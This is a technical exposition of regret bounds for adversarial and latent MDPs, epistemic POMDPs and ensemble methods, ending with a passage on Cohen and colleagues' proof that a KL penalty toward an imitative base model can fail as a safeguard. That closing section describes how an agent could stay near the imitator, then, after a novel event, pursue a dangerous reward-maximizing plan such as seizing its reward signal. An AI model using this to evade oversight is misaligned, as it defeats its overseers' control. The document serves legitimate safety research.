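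dec_γ(M, ρ) = min_p max_{ν ∈ M} E_{π∼p}[ f_ν(π_ν) − f_ν(π) − γ D²(ν(π), ρ(π)) ].

The difference f_ν(π_ν) − f_ν(π) is the regret of this round's decision if ν is true. The next term is a credit for information. In it, D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the feedback distributions for π under ν and under the learner's guess, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. The number γ sets how much regret the learner will accept for a unit of information. The learner chooses the probabilities p of its decisions to minimize the total under the worst model in the class. The coefficient is low if the learner can always find a decision that either gets close to the best reward or is likely to show that its guess is wrong.

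For a bandit with A arms, the coefficient is at most A/γ, because each pull tests only one arm. If the learner also sees the rewards the other arms would have given, the coefficient falls to order 1/γ, regardless of the number of arms.

The definition leads directly to an algorithm. In each round, the learner estimates the model from its data, uses the estimate as ρ, computes the best p and draws a decision from it. The true model is one of the candidates in the maximum, so the round's expected regret is at most dec_γ(M, ρ) plus γ times the squared distance between the truth and the estimate. Adding up the rounds gives

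Regret ≤ T · max_ρ dec_γ(M, ρ) + γ · (total estimation error),

where ρ ranges over the estimates the learner might form. The Bayes mixture is one possible estimate. For a finite class with equal prior weights, its expected total error is at most log|M|, which follows from the logarithmic-loss guarantee for mixtures. A larger γ lowers the first term and raises the second, so the learner picks a γ that balances them. For bandits, a refined version of this argument gives regret of order √(AT log A). With ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 4,800, ignoring constants, and no algorithm can improve on the order √(AT), or about 3,200.

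### When the environment can change every round

The 2022 paper by Foster and colleagues, *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, lets an opponent choose a new model from M in every round, possibly in response to the learner's earlier decisions. Regret now compares the learner with the single decision that would have earned the most over all T rounds. The paper proves that the coefficient of the convex hull governs this regret:

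dec_γ(co(M)) = max_{ρ ∈ co(M)} dec_γ(co(M), ρ).

Both the candidate models and the reference model now range over co(M).

The lower bound uses an opponent that ignores the learner and redraws the model with the same odds before each round. As with the redrawn coin, this is equivalent to a single fixed mixture from co(M), so a lower bound for fixed models applies. The proof of that bound starts from the learner's average behavior when the feedback comes from some ρ. By the definition of the coefficient, there is a model ν under which this behavior has high regret or gains little information relative to its regret. The learner can't tell ν from ρ soon enough to adapt, so it does badly under at least one of them.

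The exact theorem gives a lower bound on the sum of the regret's average and its root mean square, so it does not rule out an algorithm whose average regret is low but whose regret is occasionally very large. The theorem also compares ρ only with models whose best reward is at most slightly higher than ρ's, but this restriction makes little difference in the standard problems.

The upper bound is harder to prove, because the learner may meet each model only once and so has no chance to estimate it. The paper's algorithm instead estimates how much each decision would have earned and shifts weight toward those that would have earned more. In each round it solves one optimization problem for two things together: the probabilities of its next decision, and a rule for turning the resulting feedback into reward estimates for all the other decisions. If Π is the set of decisions, then with probability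 at least 1 − δ,

Regret ≤ T · dec_γ(co(M)) + 16γ log(|Π|/δ).

The last term depends on the number of decisions, not the number of models, since the learner only has to find a good decision. Foster and colleagues consider the upper bound the more surprising half of the result, because the lower bound needs only an opponent that redraws at random, yet the same coefficient also bounds the learner's regret against an opponent that adapts to everything it does.

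### Bandits pay nothing extra, and MDPs pay exponentially

How much harder these changes make the learner's problem depends on what the hull adds to the class. In the basic bandit problem it adds nothing, because a model is a distribution of rewards for each arm, and a mixture of such models is another model of the same kind. The same holds if the average rewards must be a linear function of the arm's features, because an average of linear functions is linear. The coefficient therefore stays at most A/γ for A arms and at most d/(4γ) for a linear bandit with d features. In hindsight, this explains why researchers had already found good algorithms for bandits with changing rewards.

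A mixture of MDPs is usually not an MDP. The current state and action don't fully determine the probabilities of what comes next, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which MDP the learner is facing. The hull of the finite MDPs is the class of latent MDPs.

Let M contain all MDPs with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where S and A are at least 2 and the total reward is between 0 and 1. For one fixed MDP from this class, the 2021 paper by Foster and colleagues bounds the coefficient by 26H²SA/γ. For the hull, the 2022 paper proves that

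dec_γ(co(M)) ≥ A^min(S−1, H) / (24γ) whenever γ ≥ A^min(S−1, H) / 6.

The condition on γ keeps the lower bound from exceeding ¼, which is necessary because the learner can lose at most 1 in any round. Combining this result with the regret theorem gives regret of order √(NT), up to logarithmic factors, where N = A^min(S−1, H) and T is at least about N. For smaller T, regret grows in proportion to T, so in the worst case the learner makes almost no progress.

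The time needed to learn is exponential but bounded, because a learner can always ignore the states, treat every policy as an arm and run a bandit algorithm. This works if the learner has enough time to try every policy.

### A combination lock with decoys

Suppose a lock takes 20 turns, each to the left or the right, and gives a prize only if all 20 are correct. A light stays on until the first mistake. The learner can repeat the turns it already knows and guess the next one. If the light goes out, the other direction was correct. The learner therefore opens the lock after at most 20 failed tries, and after ten on average.

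The light is part of the state, and a mixture can make it useless. Foster and colleagues use a construction of this kind, adapted from work by Jeongyeol Kwon and colleagues on latent MDPs. It is easiest to follow with three turns. Before each episode, someone secretly picks one of three machines with equal probability:

- The real lock keeps its light on as long as every turn is correct.
- Decoy A keeps its light on if the first turn is *wrong* and the second is correct.
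- Decoy B ignores the first turn and keeps its light on if the second is *wrong*.

The decoys never pay. The table shows what happens to each machine's light for every choice of the first two turns:

| First two turns | Light goes out at turn 1 | Light goes out at turn 2 | Light still on before turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, correct | Decoy A | Decoy B | Real lock |
| Correct, wrong | Decoy A | Real lock | Decoy B |
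| Wrong, correct | Real lock | Decoy B | Decoy A |
| Wrong, wrong | Real lock | Decoy A | Decoy B |

Every row has one machine in each column. Whatever the learner does, the light goes out at turn 1, goes out at turn 2 or stays on, each a third of the time, so the learner can't infer anything about the combination from it. The only useful feedback is the prize, which requires the real lock and three correct turns.

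The 20-turn version has 19 decoys and 21 states, one for each turn while the light is on and one for when it is off. The light stays on until the final turn in one episode out of 20, and the learner can test a sequence only in those episodes. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. The learner has to test half of them on average, which takes about ten million episodes. The version in the paper is harder because its rewards are noisy. Every episode pays out with probability one half, or slightly more if the learner plays the correct sequence on the real lock.

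The difficulty comes entirely from mixing the real lock with the decoys. The real lock by itself is an ordinary MDP that takes at most 20 failed tries to open, and there is nothing to gain from the decoys.

This direct count shows the difference more clearly than the general bounds, whose constants are loose. With 21 states, two actions and 20 steps, the upper bound for a fixed MDP is 436,800/γ, while the lower bound for mixtures is only about 43,700/γ. If the number of states grows with the number of turns, the lower bound overtakes the upper one at 25 turns and doubles with each turn after that.

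The lock is also a worst case. The agent that bets on an unknown two-faced coin faces a latent MDP too, but it can identify the MDP after a single toss. Mixtures are hard to learn when the episode doesn't reveal which MDP is in force. The theorem proves that such mixtures exist, but doesn't establish how common they are in practice.

### Is the learner's own uncertainty to blame?

A Bayesian learner's mixture over MDPs also belongs to co(M), which might suggest that uncertainty alone makes learning exponentially expensive. For finite MDPs it does not. If one MDP is true and stays in place, the learner can use a mixture as its estimate and still have a polynomial bound. The candidate truths remain in M, and only the reference model moves into the hull:

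| Situation | Possible truths | Reference models | Coefficient for finite MDPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, estimate stays in M | M | M | At most 26H²SA/γ |
| Fixed model, estimate is a mixture | M | co(M) | At most 26H²SA/γ |
| Model may change every round | co(M) | co(M) | At least A^min(S−1, H)/(24γ), for large enough γ |

The 2021 paper by Foster and colleagues proves the bound in the first two rows for any reference model, even one outside the hull. The proof first replaces the worst-case model with a draw from a worst-case prior that the learner knows. Under mild conditions, this leaves the coefficient unchanged. The learner then uses *posterior sampling*: it draws an MDP from that prior and follows that MDP's best policy for the episode. On average, its policies visit each state and action as often as the best policies of the candidate MDPs would, so the learner is likely to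 encounter any error in the reference model that matters to those policies. Each step has only SA combinations of state and action, which limits where errors can occur.

In the lock problem, a learner that faces the real lock in every episode can combine what it learns across episodes, even if it initially thought it might have a decoy. Redrawing the machine each episode removes this advantage.

For other classes, allowing the reference model to be a mixture can raise the bounds on how hard learning is, even when the true model is fixed. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, prove a lower bound that ranges over references in co(M), although the true model is a single member of M. So the mixed references in the earlier upper bound were "not simply an artifact" of its proof. The paper also points to a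 class for which the bound with references in M and the bound with references in co(M) are arbitrarily far apart.

A search through 1,000 boxes shows how such a gap can arise. One box contains a prize worth 1, which never moves, and the learner has 1,000 models, one for each box the prize could be in. If the learner guesses box 7, opening it either wins the prize or refutes the guess, so the coefficient is zero for every γ of at least ½. If the guess is instead a mixture that gives every box a one-in-a-thousand chance, any box the learner opens is already expected to be empty, so finding it empty earns almost no credit for information. The coefficient is then still about 0.7 at γ = 100 and does not reach zero until γ is about 340.

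The learner with definite guesses can make up to 999 wrong guesses before it finds the prize. Each one adds 2 to its total estimation error, for a maximum of 1,998. At γ = ½ the regret bound is then 999, exactly the worst case for opening boxes one by one. The mixture's expected total error is at most log 1,000, or 6.9, but its coefficient is larger. Definite guesses reduce the coefficient term of the bound only by increasing the estimation error term.

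Drawing one model at random from the mixture doesn't remove the added difficulty of facing mixtures either. A later revision of the 2021 paper cites a result that a randomized estimate has no statistical advantage over a blend, apart from constant factors, although it can be easier to compute with.

A *proper* estimate, one that stays inside M, gives a better bound only if its total error is also low. This is easy if M is convex, because any mixture of its models is in M. The class of finite MDPs is not convex, but the learner can still form good proper estimates by averaging the transition probabilities separately for each state, action and step. This produces another MDP, whereas averaging whole MDPs produces a latent MDP. Foster and colleagues give an efficient proper estimator whose total error is of order HS²A, up to logarithmic factors. Using it with their decision rule gives regret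 of order √(H⁴S³A²T), which is polynomial but well above the best possible order of √(HSAT).

### Mixing only the parts that change

Many environments fall between the two extremes. A robot may face the same physics every day while its tasks change. Foster and colleagues' 2022 bound is too pessimistic here because it also allows the physics to change.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments*, address this by convexifying only part of the class. They group the models into cells, and each cell also specifies the policy that regret is measured against. The environment commits to one cell at the start and can then choose any model in that cell each round. The relevant class is the union of the cells' convex hulls, so it includes mixtures of models within a cell but not across cells. If every model has its own cell, the model stays fixed across rounds and no mixtures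 are added. If every cell contains all the models and the cells differ only in the comparison policy, the class is the full hull co(M).

The regret bound has the same two parts as before:

Regret ≤ log(number of cells)/η + T · (decision cost).

The parameter η plays the role of 1/γ. The decision cost is bounded above by a version of the decision-estimation coefficient for the partly mixed class, with KL divergence in place of Hellinger distance. Smaller cells leave fewer mixtures to handle but more cells to tell apart.

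For MDPs with fixed transitions and changing rewards, all models in a cell have the same transition probabilities. Averaging them keeps those transitions and averages only the rewards, so the exponential difficulty does not arise. Liu and colleagues conclude that learning is essentially as easy as when nothing changes, provided the set of possible reward functions is convex. Earlier work had shown this for special cases, including finite MDPs and some with linear structure. In the lock problem, the real lock and the decoys have different transitions, so they would be in different cells and could not cancel each other's feedback.

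A learner may also choose larger cells than the environment requires. It then guards against changes that will never happen, but it has fewer cells to distinguish. Liu and colleagues use this tradeoff in an environment that never changes to get regret of order √T for a class of MDPs whose optimal values are linear in known features. The best previous bound was of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

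### Limits on data, not on computing time

These bounds are measured in rounds of interaction. A faster computer would not open the lock with decoys in fewer rounds, because the feedback contains no information about the combination until the learner tests the right sequence. For the same reason, the exponential lower bound does not depend on any conjecture about which computations are hard. A learner could avoid this bound only by getting different feedback, such as a label showing which machine is in use, or by knowing more about the environment in advance.

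A good regret bound does not guarantee a practical algorithm either. The 2022 algorithm needs time and memory proportional to the number of decisions, and an MDP with 21 states, two actions and 20 steps can have 2⁴²⁰ deterministic policies. For a fixed finite MDP, the 2021 paper avoids this problem by using linear programming to find good exploratory policies in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

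## Test problems and trained agents: acts that no single hypothesis recommends

The regret bounds concern a learner with many rounds ahead of it. A trained agent often gets a single episode in a new environment and has to act well while still uncertain. Its best action may then be one it would never take if it knew which hypothesis was true.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that feeds otters. At each zoo, the robot sees a hand-drawn map that marks the otter enclosure. It can follow the map or peek through the windows of all the habitats, which finds the otters 95% of the time. After training in a limited number of zoos, the robot reads the maps of those zoos perfectly, so following the map is the best policy in each. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should peek, even though peeking was never the best policy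 in training.

The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is a fully observed MDP, but the robot is uncertain how to read new maps. Ghosh and colleagues represent this uncertainty as a latent MDP in which the agent's own posterior gives the probability of each candidate MDP. They call it an *epistemic POMDP* (partially observable MDP). If the true MDP is drawn from the agent's prior, a policy's value in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in the real environment. Learning an unknown latent MDP can take exponentially many episodes, but here the agent already has the candidates and their probabilities, so it only has to plan. Even planning is intractable in all but the simplest problems.

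### An action that is optimal in neither MDP

One of the paper's proofs uses two MDPs with three actions. The agent thinks the MDPs equally likely, and the rewards per step are:

| Action | MDP A | MDP B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −½ |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −½ |

An agent that knew the MDP would always choose switch 1 in A and switch 2 in B. A *memoryless* policy depends only on the current state, which doesn't reveal the MDP, so either switch loses half a point per step on average. The best memoryless policy is therefore to stay forever, although staying is optimal in neither MDP. No combination of the two optimal policies ever stays, because neither policy does.

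The payoffs are the same as in the earlier bet on a two-faced coin, where passing risked nothing and revealed the coin. Here staying reveals nothing, so the agent must risk a loss to learn which MDP it is in. An agent that remembers its rewards can try switch 1 once, at an expected loss of half a point, and then earn 1 per step for the rest of the episode. With discount factor γ, this is worth −½ + γ/(1 − γ), which is better than staying whenever γ is above ⅓. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 8.5, compared with 10 for an agent that knew the MDP from the start. So staying forever is the right policy only for an agent that can't remember its rewards or hardly values the future.

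An action can also be optimal in nearly every candidate and be a bad choice. In a second construction, switching earns 1 in one MDP and loses a large amount in another. If the first MDP has a probability of 99% and the loss in the second is 199, switching loses an average of 1 per step, while choosing at random between switching and staying loses half as much.

### Guessing again after a mistake

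In another of the paper's problems, the agent must label an image. Each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the agent keeps seeing the same image until it guesses correctly. Suppose three labels have posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent with memory should guess the most likely label first and eliminate labels as they fail. It makes no wrong guesses with probability 0.5, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.2, so its average penalty is 0.7.

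A memoryless agent can't eliminate anything, so it should guess at random. If it names label y with probability π(y) and y is correct, it makes an average of 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses first. The expected cost is

Σ p(y) (1/π(y) − 1),

where p(y) is the posterior probability of y. Raising π(y) slightly saves p(y)/π(y)² per unit of probability. At the optimum this saving is the same for every label, so π(y) must be proportional to √p(y). In the example, the agent should name the three labels about 42%, 32% and 26% of the time, which costs about 1.9 wrong guesses. Guessing in proportion to p(y) costs exactly 2, the same as giving all three labels equal chances. Always repeating the most likely label costs nothing half the time and never succeeds the other half.

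Under every hypothesis, the image has one label and the best policy names it at once. A second, different guess is useful only to an agent that may have been wrong the first time. Elimination and random guessing are both rational responses to that possibility, and elimination is better if the agent can remember its earlier guesses. If only the first guess counted, the agent should name the most likely label, which is also the best policy under some of its hypotheses.

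Ghosh and colleagues trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on this task with 10,000 pictures of clothing, ten possible labels and a limit of 20 guesses. When the agent mislabeled a new picture, it repeated the same wrong label until it ran out of guesses. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that eliminated labels, did equally well in training and better on new pictures. For example, if the first guess were right 90% of the time, an agent that repeated its mistakes would average two wrong guesses per picture, while one that guessed at random after the first mistake would average about 0.9. Rahme, a co-author of the paper, notes in the thesis *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) that even an agent that always guesses at random eventually finds the right label.

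An agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain, though, so adding randomness everywhere is not a general remedy. One example is a maze with ten forks in a row, where the exit is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right and every wrong turn leads back to the start. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the first fork and then keeps going in the same direction, so it succeeds on half of its attempts. A policy that tosses a coin at every fork succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, and one that always turns left never finds an exit on the right.

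### Training several policies to agree

Ghosh and colleagues developed LEEP ("linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP") to apply the idea to problems too large for exact planning. It trains several policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels, which serves as a rough draw from the posterior. A combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any member gives it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Each member's objective is the reward on its own levels minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the combined policy.

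The penalty matters because good policies for different MDPs can combine badly. In the problem with two switches, one separately trained member would always choose switch 1 and the other would always choose switch 2. Their combination would choose a switch at random and lose half a point per step. A theorem in the paper shows that joint training with a strong enough penalty recovers the best memoryless policy for the sampled MDPs, though this penalty has a slightly different form from the one in LEEP.

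The main experiment used four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new game levels automatically. An ensemble of four policies trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new levels. Over five random seeds, it earned higher average returns on the new levels than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's performance on new levels fell during training until it was worse than random play, while the ensemble's did not.

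Tests of LEEP variants on Maze and Heist help explain the gain. A plain mixture of separately trained policies beat PPO but not LEEP, so the ensemble accounted for only part of the improvement. Averaging the members instead of taking their maximum also gave worse results, because averaging dilutes an action to which only one member gives high probability, while the maximum preserves it. Distral, another method that trains linked policies, learned the training levels faster but did not do better on new ones.

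Four policies only roughly approximate a posterior. The researchers chose games in which earlier work had found a large gap between training and test performance, and they tuned the penalty on Maze, one of the games where LEEP won. They measured returns but did not check whether the combined policy took actions that no separately trained policy would take. The results support training for the epistemic POMDP, but they are only indirect evidence that such actions produced the gains.

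### Changing the model in the middle of a plan

Some agents keep an ensemble of *dynamics models*, networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. They use these models to simulate where a plan would lead. At each simulated step, one model makes the prediction, and the agent can either keep the same model throughout or draw a new one every time.

A robot plans to drive ten steps along a ledge, with an edge 8 cm away on each side. One model predicts that it will drift 1 cm left at every step, and the other predicts 1 cm right. Under either model, the robot falls off at the eighth step. But if the planner redraws the model at each step with equal chances, as with the coin redrawn for every toss, most of the drifts cancel and the robot reaches an edge in only 2.3% of the simulated runs. The planner would therefore judge the plan fairly safe, although it fails under every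 model in the ensemble.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, tested both options in a planning method called PETS, with five networks and 20 imagined trajectories per plan. They noted that keeping one network per trajectory fits the assumption that the unknown physics doesn't change. It also lets the planner distinguish uncertainty caused by a lack of data, which shows up as differences between networks, from randomness in the environment. On four simulated control tasks, however, more advanced ways of carrying uncertainty through a plan improved results only slightly, and the type of network mattered more. PETS replans after every real step, which probably limits the harm from a bad long-range forecast.

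The distinction still matters in practice. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that drawing a model independently at each step generally can't replace keeping one model fixed for the episode. Yet redrawing at each step remains the typical way to use such ensembles, according to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026).

Redrawing at each step is equivalent to planning in an ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities are the posterior averages. *EUBRL* (2025) describes this *mean MDP* as a simple and effective substitute for full Bayesian planning, which usually requires too much computation. In the guessing problem, the mean MDP redraws the correct label before each guess, so the best policy is to repeat the most likely label, with one wrong guess expected on average. In the real problem, that policy has a one-half chance of never guessing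 correctly. Updating the posterior and replanning after each wrong guess can fix this, because the agent would then move on to the next label.

Posterior sampling has the opposite weakness. It follows the best policy of a single sampled MDP, so it never takes an action that no hypothesis recommends. In the guessing problem, it would pick a label in proportion to its probability and repeat it for the whole episode, which fails 62% of the time. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020) explains that, in general, the sampled MDP contains no uncertainty, so its best policy never takes a step just to gather information.

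Posterior sampling was designed for agents that can learn between repeated episodes in the same environment. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proves bounds on the method's regret in that setting. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) reports from earlier work that an agent tends to need less data when it follows one sampled policy for a suitable stretch of time than when it resamples at every step. An agent that keeps switching policies may never follow one long enough to reach distant parts of the environment and learn about them.

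### Later tests on fixed data sets

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested the epistemic POMDP on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed data set without trying anything out. Most offline methods are conservative and penalize actions that the data do not cover, but the new method, NEUBAY, has no such penalty. It trains an ensemble of 100 dynamics models, uses the same model throughout each imagined trajectory, and gives the agent a memory so that it can adapt during the test.

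A slot machine with two arms illustrates the intended advantage. One arm pays out half the time, and the data contain no pulls of the other. A sufficiently conservative agent stays with the familiar arm for all 100 pulls. NEUBAY's agent briefly tries the unknown arm and then commits to whichever seems better. It loses a little if the unknown arm is worse and gains much more if that arm is far better. Here too, no single hypothesis recommends trying an arm before committing, since under each one the agent already knows which arm is better.

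On 33 data sets of simulated robot tasks, NEUBAY had the best average score on seven, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality data sets but on only 3 of 15 whose data covered a narrow range of behavior. On all four groups of tasks, its average was below that of the best conservative method with which the paper compared it. The researchers also removed the agent's memory, with these average scores:

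| Group of tasks | Data sets | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 3 | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 4 | 43.2 | 1.3 |

Memory was essential in the mazes, helped moderately in two other groups and slightly hurt in one. The comparison excludes tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero. Ni and colleagues tuned their method for each data set using its performance in the true environment. This is standard practice in the field, but an agent with only fixed data could not do it.

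The best way to combine candidates also depends on the goal. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) looks for policies that do well in the worst of many candidate models. Planning in a single model that averaged the candidates gave worse results than treating them one by one, even when the averaged model was small enough to solve.

### Weak chess players and a stronger imitator

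Averaging can also make an agent better than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on the written moves of human chess games from the website Lichess. Each network's training data included only games by players up to a certain rating, with no information about ratings and no explicit rules of chess. The networks with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of roughly 1,500, but the network with a limit of 1,500 did not surpass the players it imitated.

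The improvement depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move with the probability it learned. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. Suppose three players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise make one particular blunder, different for each player. On average, they play the best move 40% of the time and each blunder 20%. At a temperature near zero, a network that learned these averages would almost always play the best move, even though each player most often blunders.

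The paper proves that if each player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, an imitator at temperature 1 earns the average of the players' rewards, so it can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. This helps only if the vote is better than the best player, which requires the players to make different errors. If all three players in the example had the same favorite blunder, the imitator would make it 60% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at a low temperature.

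When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.001, the network trained on the weakest players matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, on 29.6% of its moves, up from 22.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed to surpass its players because their choices were less varied. They found less variety in the games with higher rating limits, but could measure it only in positions that occur often.

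The chess results don't establish that combining *different* players was necessary. The paper proves that a low temperature can also improve on a single player who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random, so some of the gain could come from removing each player's own inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues caution that their experiments show that the model removes errors, and give no evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

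In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used invented facts, which let them control the errors directly. They simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A small language model trained on text from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to that of the individual experts.

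Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if experts write more about what they know. In a second experiment, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects. This works like the gate in a mixture of experts, except that the weights come from the training data.

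The third experiment used questions that required combining facts from two experts, neither of whom could answer alone. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which facts tend to occur together. Writing out the intermediate step raised this to over 60%. These answers are new in a stronger sense than the chess moves, since no expert would have given them even occasionally.

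Drawing more votes does not correct a shared error. *PETS* (2026), unrelated to the planning method of the same name, tested majority voting over repeated answers from language models and found little benefit from extra samples when the majority was systematically wrong.

### When the weights are wrong

Peeking, eliminating labels and playing the crowd's favorite move are thus new policies that averaging can produce, and they can beat those of the individual hypotheses or players. But the gain depends on the weights on the hypotheses. In the problem with two switches, staying is the best memoryless policy only while the probability of MDP A is between ⅓ and ⅔. If the two MDPs are equally likely but seven of an ensemble's ten members resemble A, switch 1 appears to gain 0.1 per step on average but actually loses 0.5.

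The small test problems assume a correct posterior, so they can't show whether trained ensembles approximate one well enough. They also can't show how often novel actions are worth taking, because their designers chose the rewards to make the effect clear. NEUBAY's results with and without memory come closer to measuring how often they are, and the benefit of memory ranged from decisive to slightly negative.

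## Theorem and experiment: optimizing against an averaged imitator

An imitator that averages over hypotheses gives some probability to acts that the imitated person would never commit. This does little harm while the imitator only imitates, because it rarely chooses those acts. The danger is greater when another system searches the imitator's range of behavior for whatever earns the most reward, as can happen in RLHF with a KL penalty toward an imitative base model. Cohen and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the KL penalty can fail as a safeguard, and they look for signs of the same failure in a real language model.

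In the paper's setting, an agent and its environment exchange actions and observations in a single sequence that never restarts. A trusted person chooses the first actions. This person may make mistakes but must reliably avoid the particular outcomes that the designers fear. The Bayes mixture ξ learns to imitate the person from this record. The agent then takes over and maximizes a utility function, subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from ξ. The utility function is an imperfect substitute for what the designers want, and the paper assumes that policies very close to its maximum are dangerous. An agent might, for instance, seize control of its own reward signal. The limit therefore has to keep the agent well below the maximum.

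### The price of following one hypothesis

The bound on a Bayes mixture's logarithmic loss also limits what it costs to follow one hypothesis. If a hypothesis ν has posterior weight w, then for every sequence a of future actions,

ξ(a) ≥ w ν(a), and therefore ln(ν(a)/ξ(a)) ≤ ln(1/w).

Averaging the second inequality over sequences drawn from ν gives KL(ν‖ξ) ≤ ln(1/w). An agent can therefore follow a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1000 forever, and its total KL divergence from ξ will be at most about 6.9 nats.

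Suppose a teacher ignores one message in ten, at random. The imitator gives this hypothesis a weight of 999/1000 and gives the remaining 1/1000 to the hypothesis that the teacher never answers. An agent in the teacher's place then ignores every message:

| Messages ignored in a row | Divergence from the imitator (nats) | Divergence from the teacher (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
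| 3 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 23 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 230 |

The two columns grow apart because the imitator uses the agent's silences as evidence about the teacher. After four silences, it assigns 91% probability to the teacher never answering, so further silences add almost nothing to the agent's divergence from the imitator. The real teacher has not changed, so each new silence still adds 2.3 nats to the agent's divergence from the teacher.

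The gap can even be infinite. Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that a proposed policy and a trusted policy can both be as close as you like to a base policy while the proposed policy is infinitely far from the trusted one. For example, suppose the trusted person never presses a certain button and the imitator presses it with probability 0.5%. The person's divergence from the imitator is −ln(0.995), or about 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes presses the button and the person never does. Training an imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small, but this doesn't guarantee the small KL(agent‖person) that safety requires.

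KL divergence is still a better safeguard than some alternatives. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. If a person never causes a disaster and an agent causes it 1% of the time, this distance can be as small as 0.01, while the KL divergence is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely than under the base policy are ones that maximize the flawed utility function, even if the base policy is the trusted person. A limit on KL divergence from a perfect copy of the person would at least rule out everything the person never does, so the weakness of the KL safeguard comes from imperfect imitation.

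### Theorem 1: a simple plan and a new situation

The remaining question is how much weight the imitator gives to dangerous behavior. Cohen and colleagues answer it for *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized learner whose hypotheses are all the programs that output probabilities. A program of n bits has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, and let an *event* be any condition on the history so far, such as "the agent has just received its first message in Welsh".

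In words, Theorem 1 states that when a simple event happens for the first time, some policy gets nearly the highest possible utility from then on and stays close to the imitator. More exactly, there is a constant d such that the following holds for every utility function U and every event E. If E first happens after the history x, then for any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π with a value above v and

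KL(π‖ξ) < Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(x)) + d.

One bit is about 0.69 nats. The paper states the limit as Δ/log 2, which is looser than its proof gives. The constant d covers the code for a search through possible futures, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. It doesn't depend on the event, when the event happens or how long the agent acts afterward.

The proof modifies a copy of each hypothesis, a program that predicts the person's actions. The copy makes the same predictions as the original until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. The extra code needs the utility function, a test for E and a threshold at which the search stops. That threshold is v ξ(x), the target value times the mixture's probability for the history, because the search can compute values in this scaled form. The copy is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so its prior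 weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.

Until E happens, a hypothesis and its twin make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. Since every hypothesis has a twin, the twins together hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the posterior. After E, all the twins follow the same policy π, so ξ(a) ≥ 2^−Δ π(a) for every sequence of actions a. The inequality for a single hypothesis then gives the limit of Δ bits.

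This argument doesn't depend on who is being imitated. The twins keep their share even if the person has behaved impeccably for decades, because the record can't show how the person would behave after something that has never happened. The agent can also copy the imitator without using any of its allowance until a suitable event occurs, and then use all of it.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the limit either. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the simplest event yet to occur takes more bits to describe. By Proposition 2, the complexity of that simplest event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

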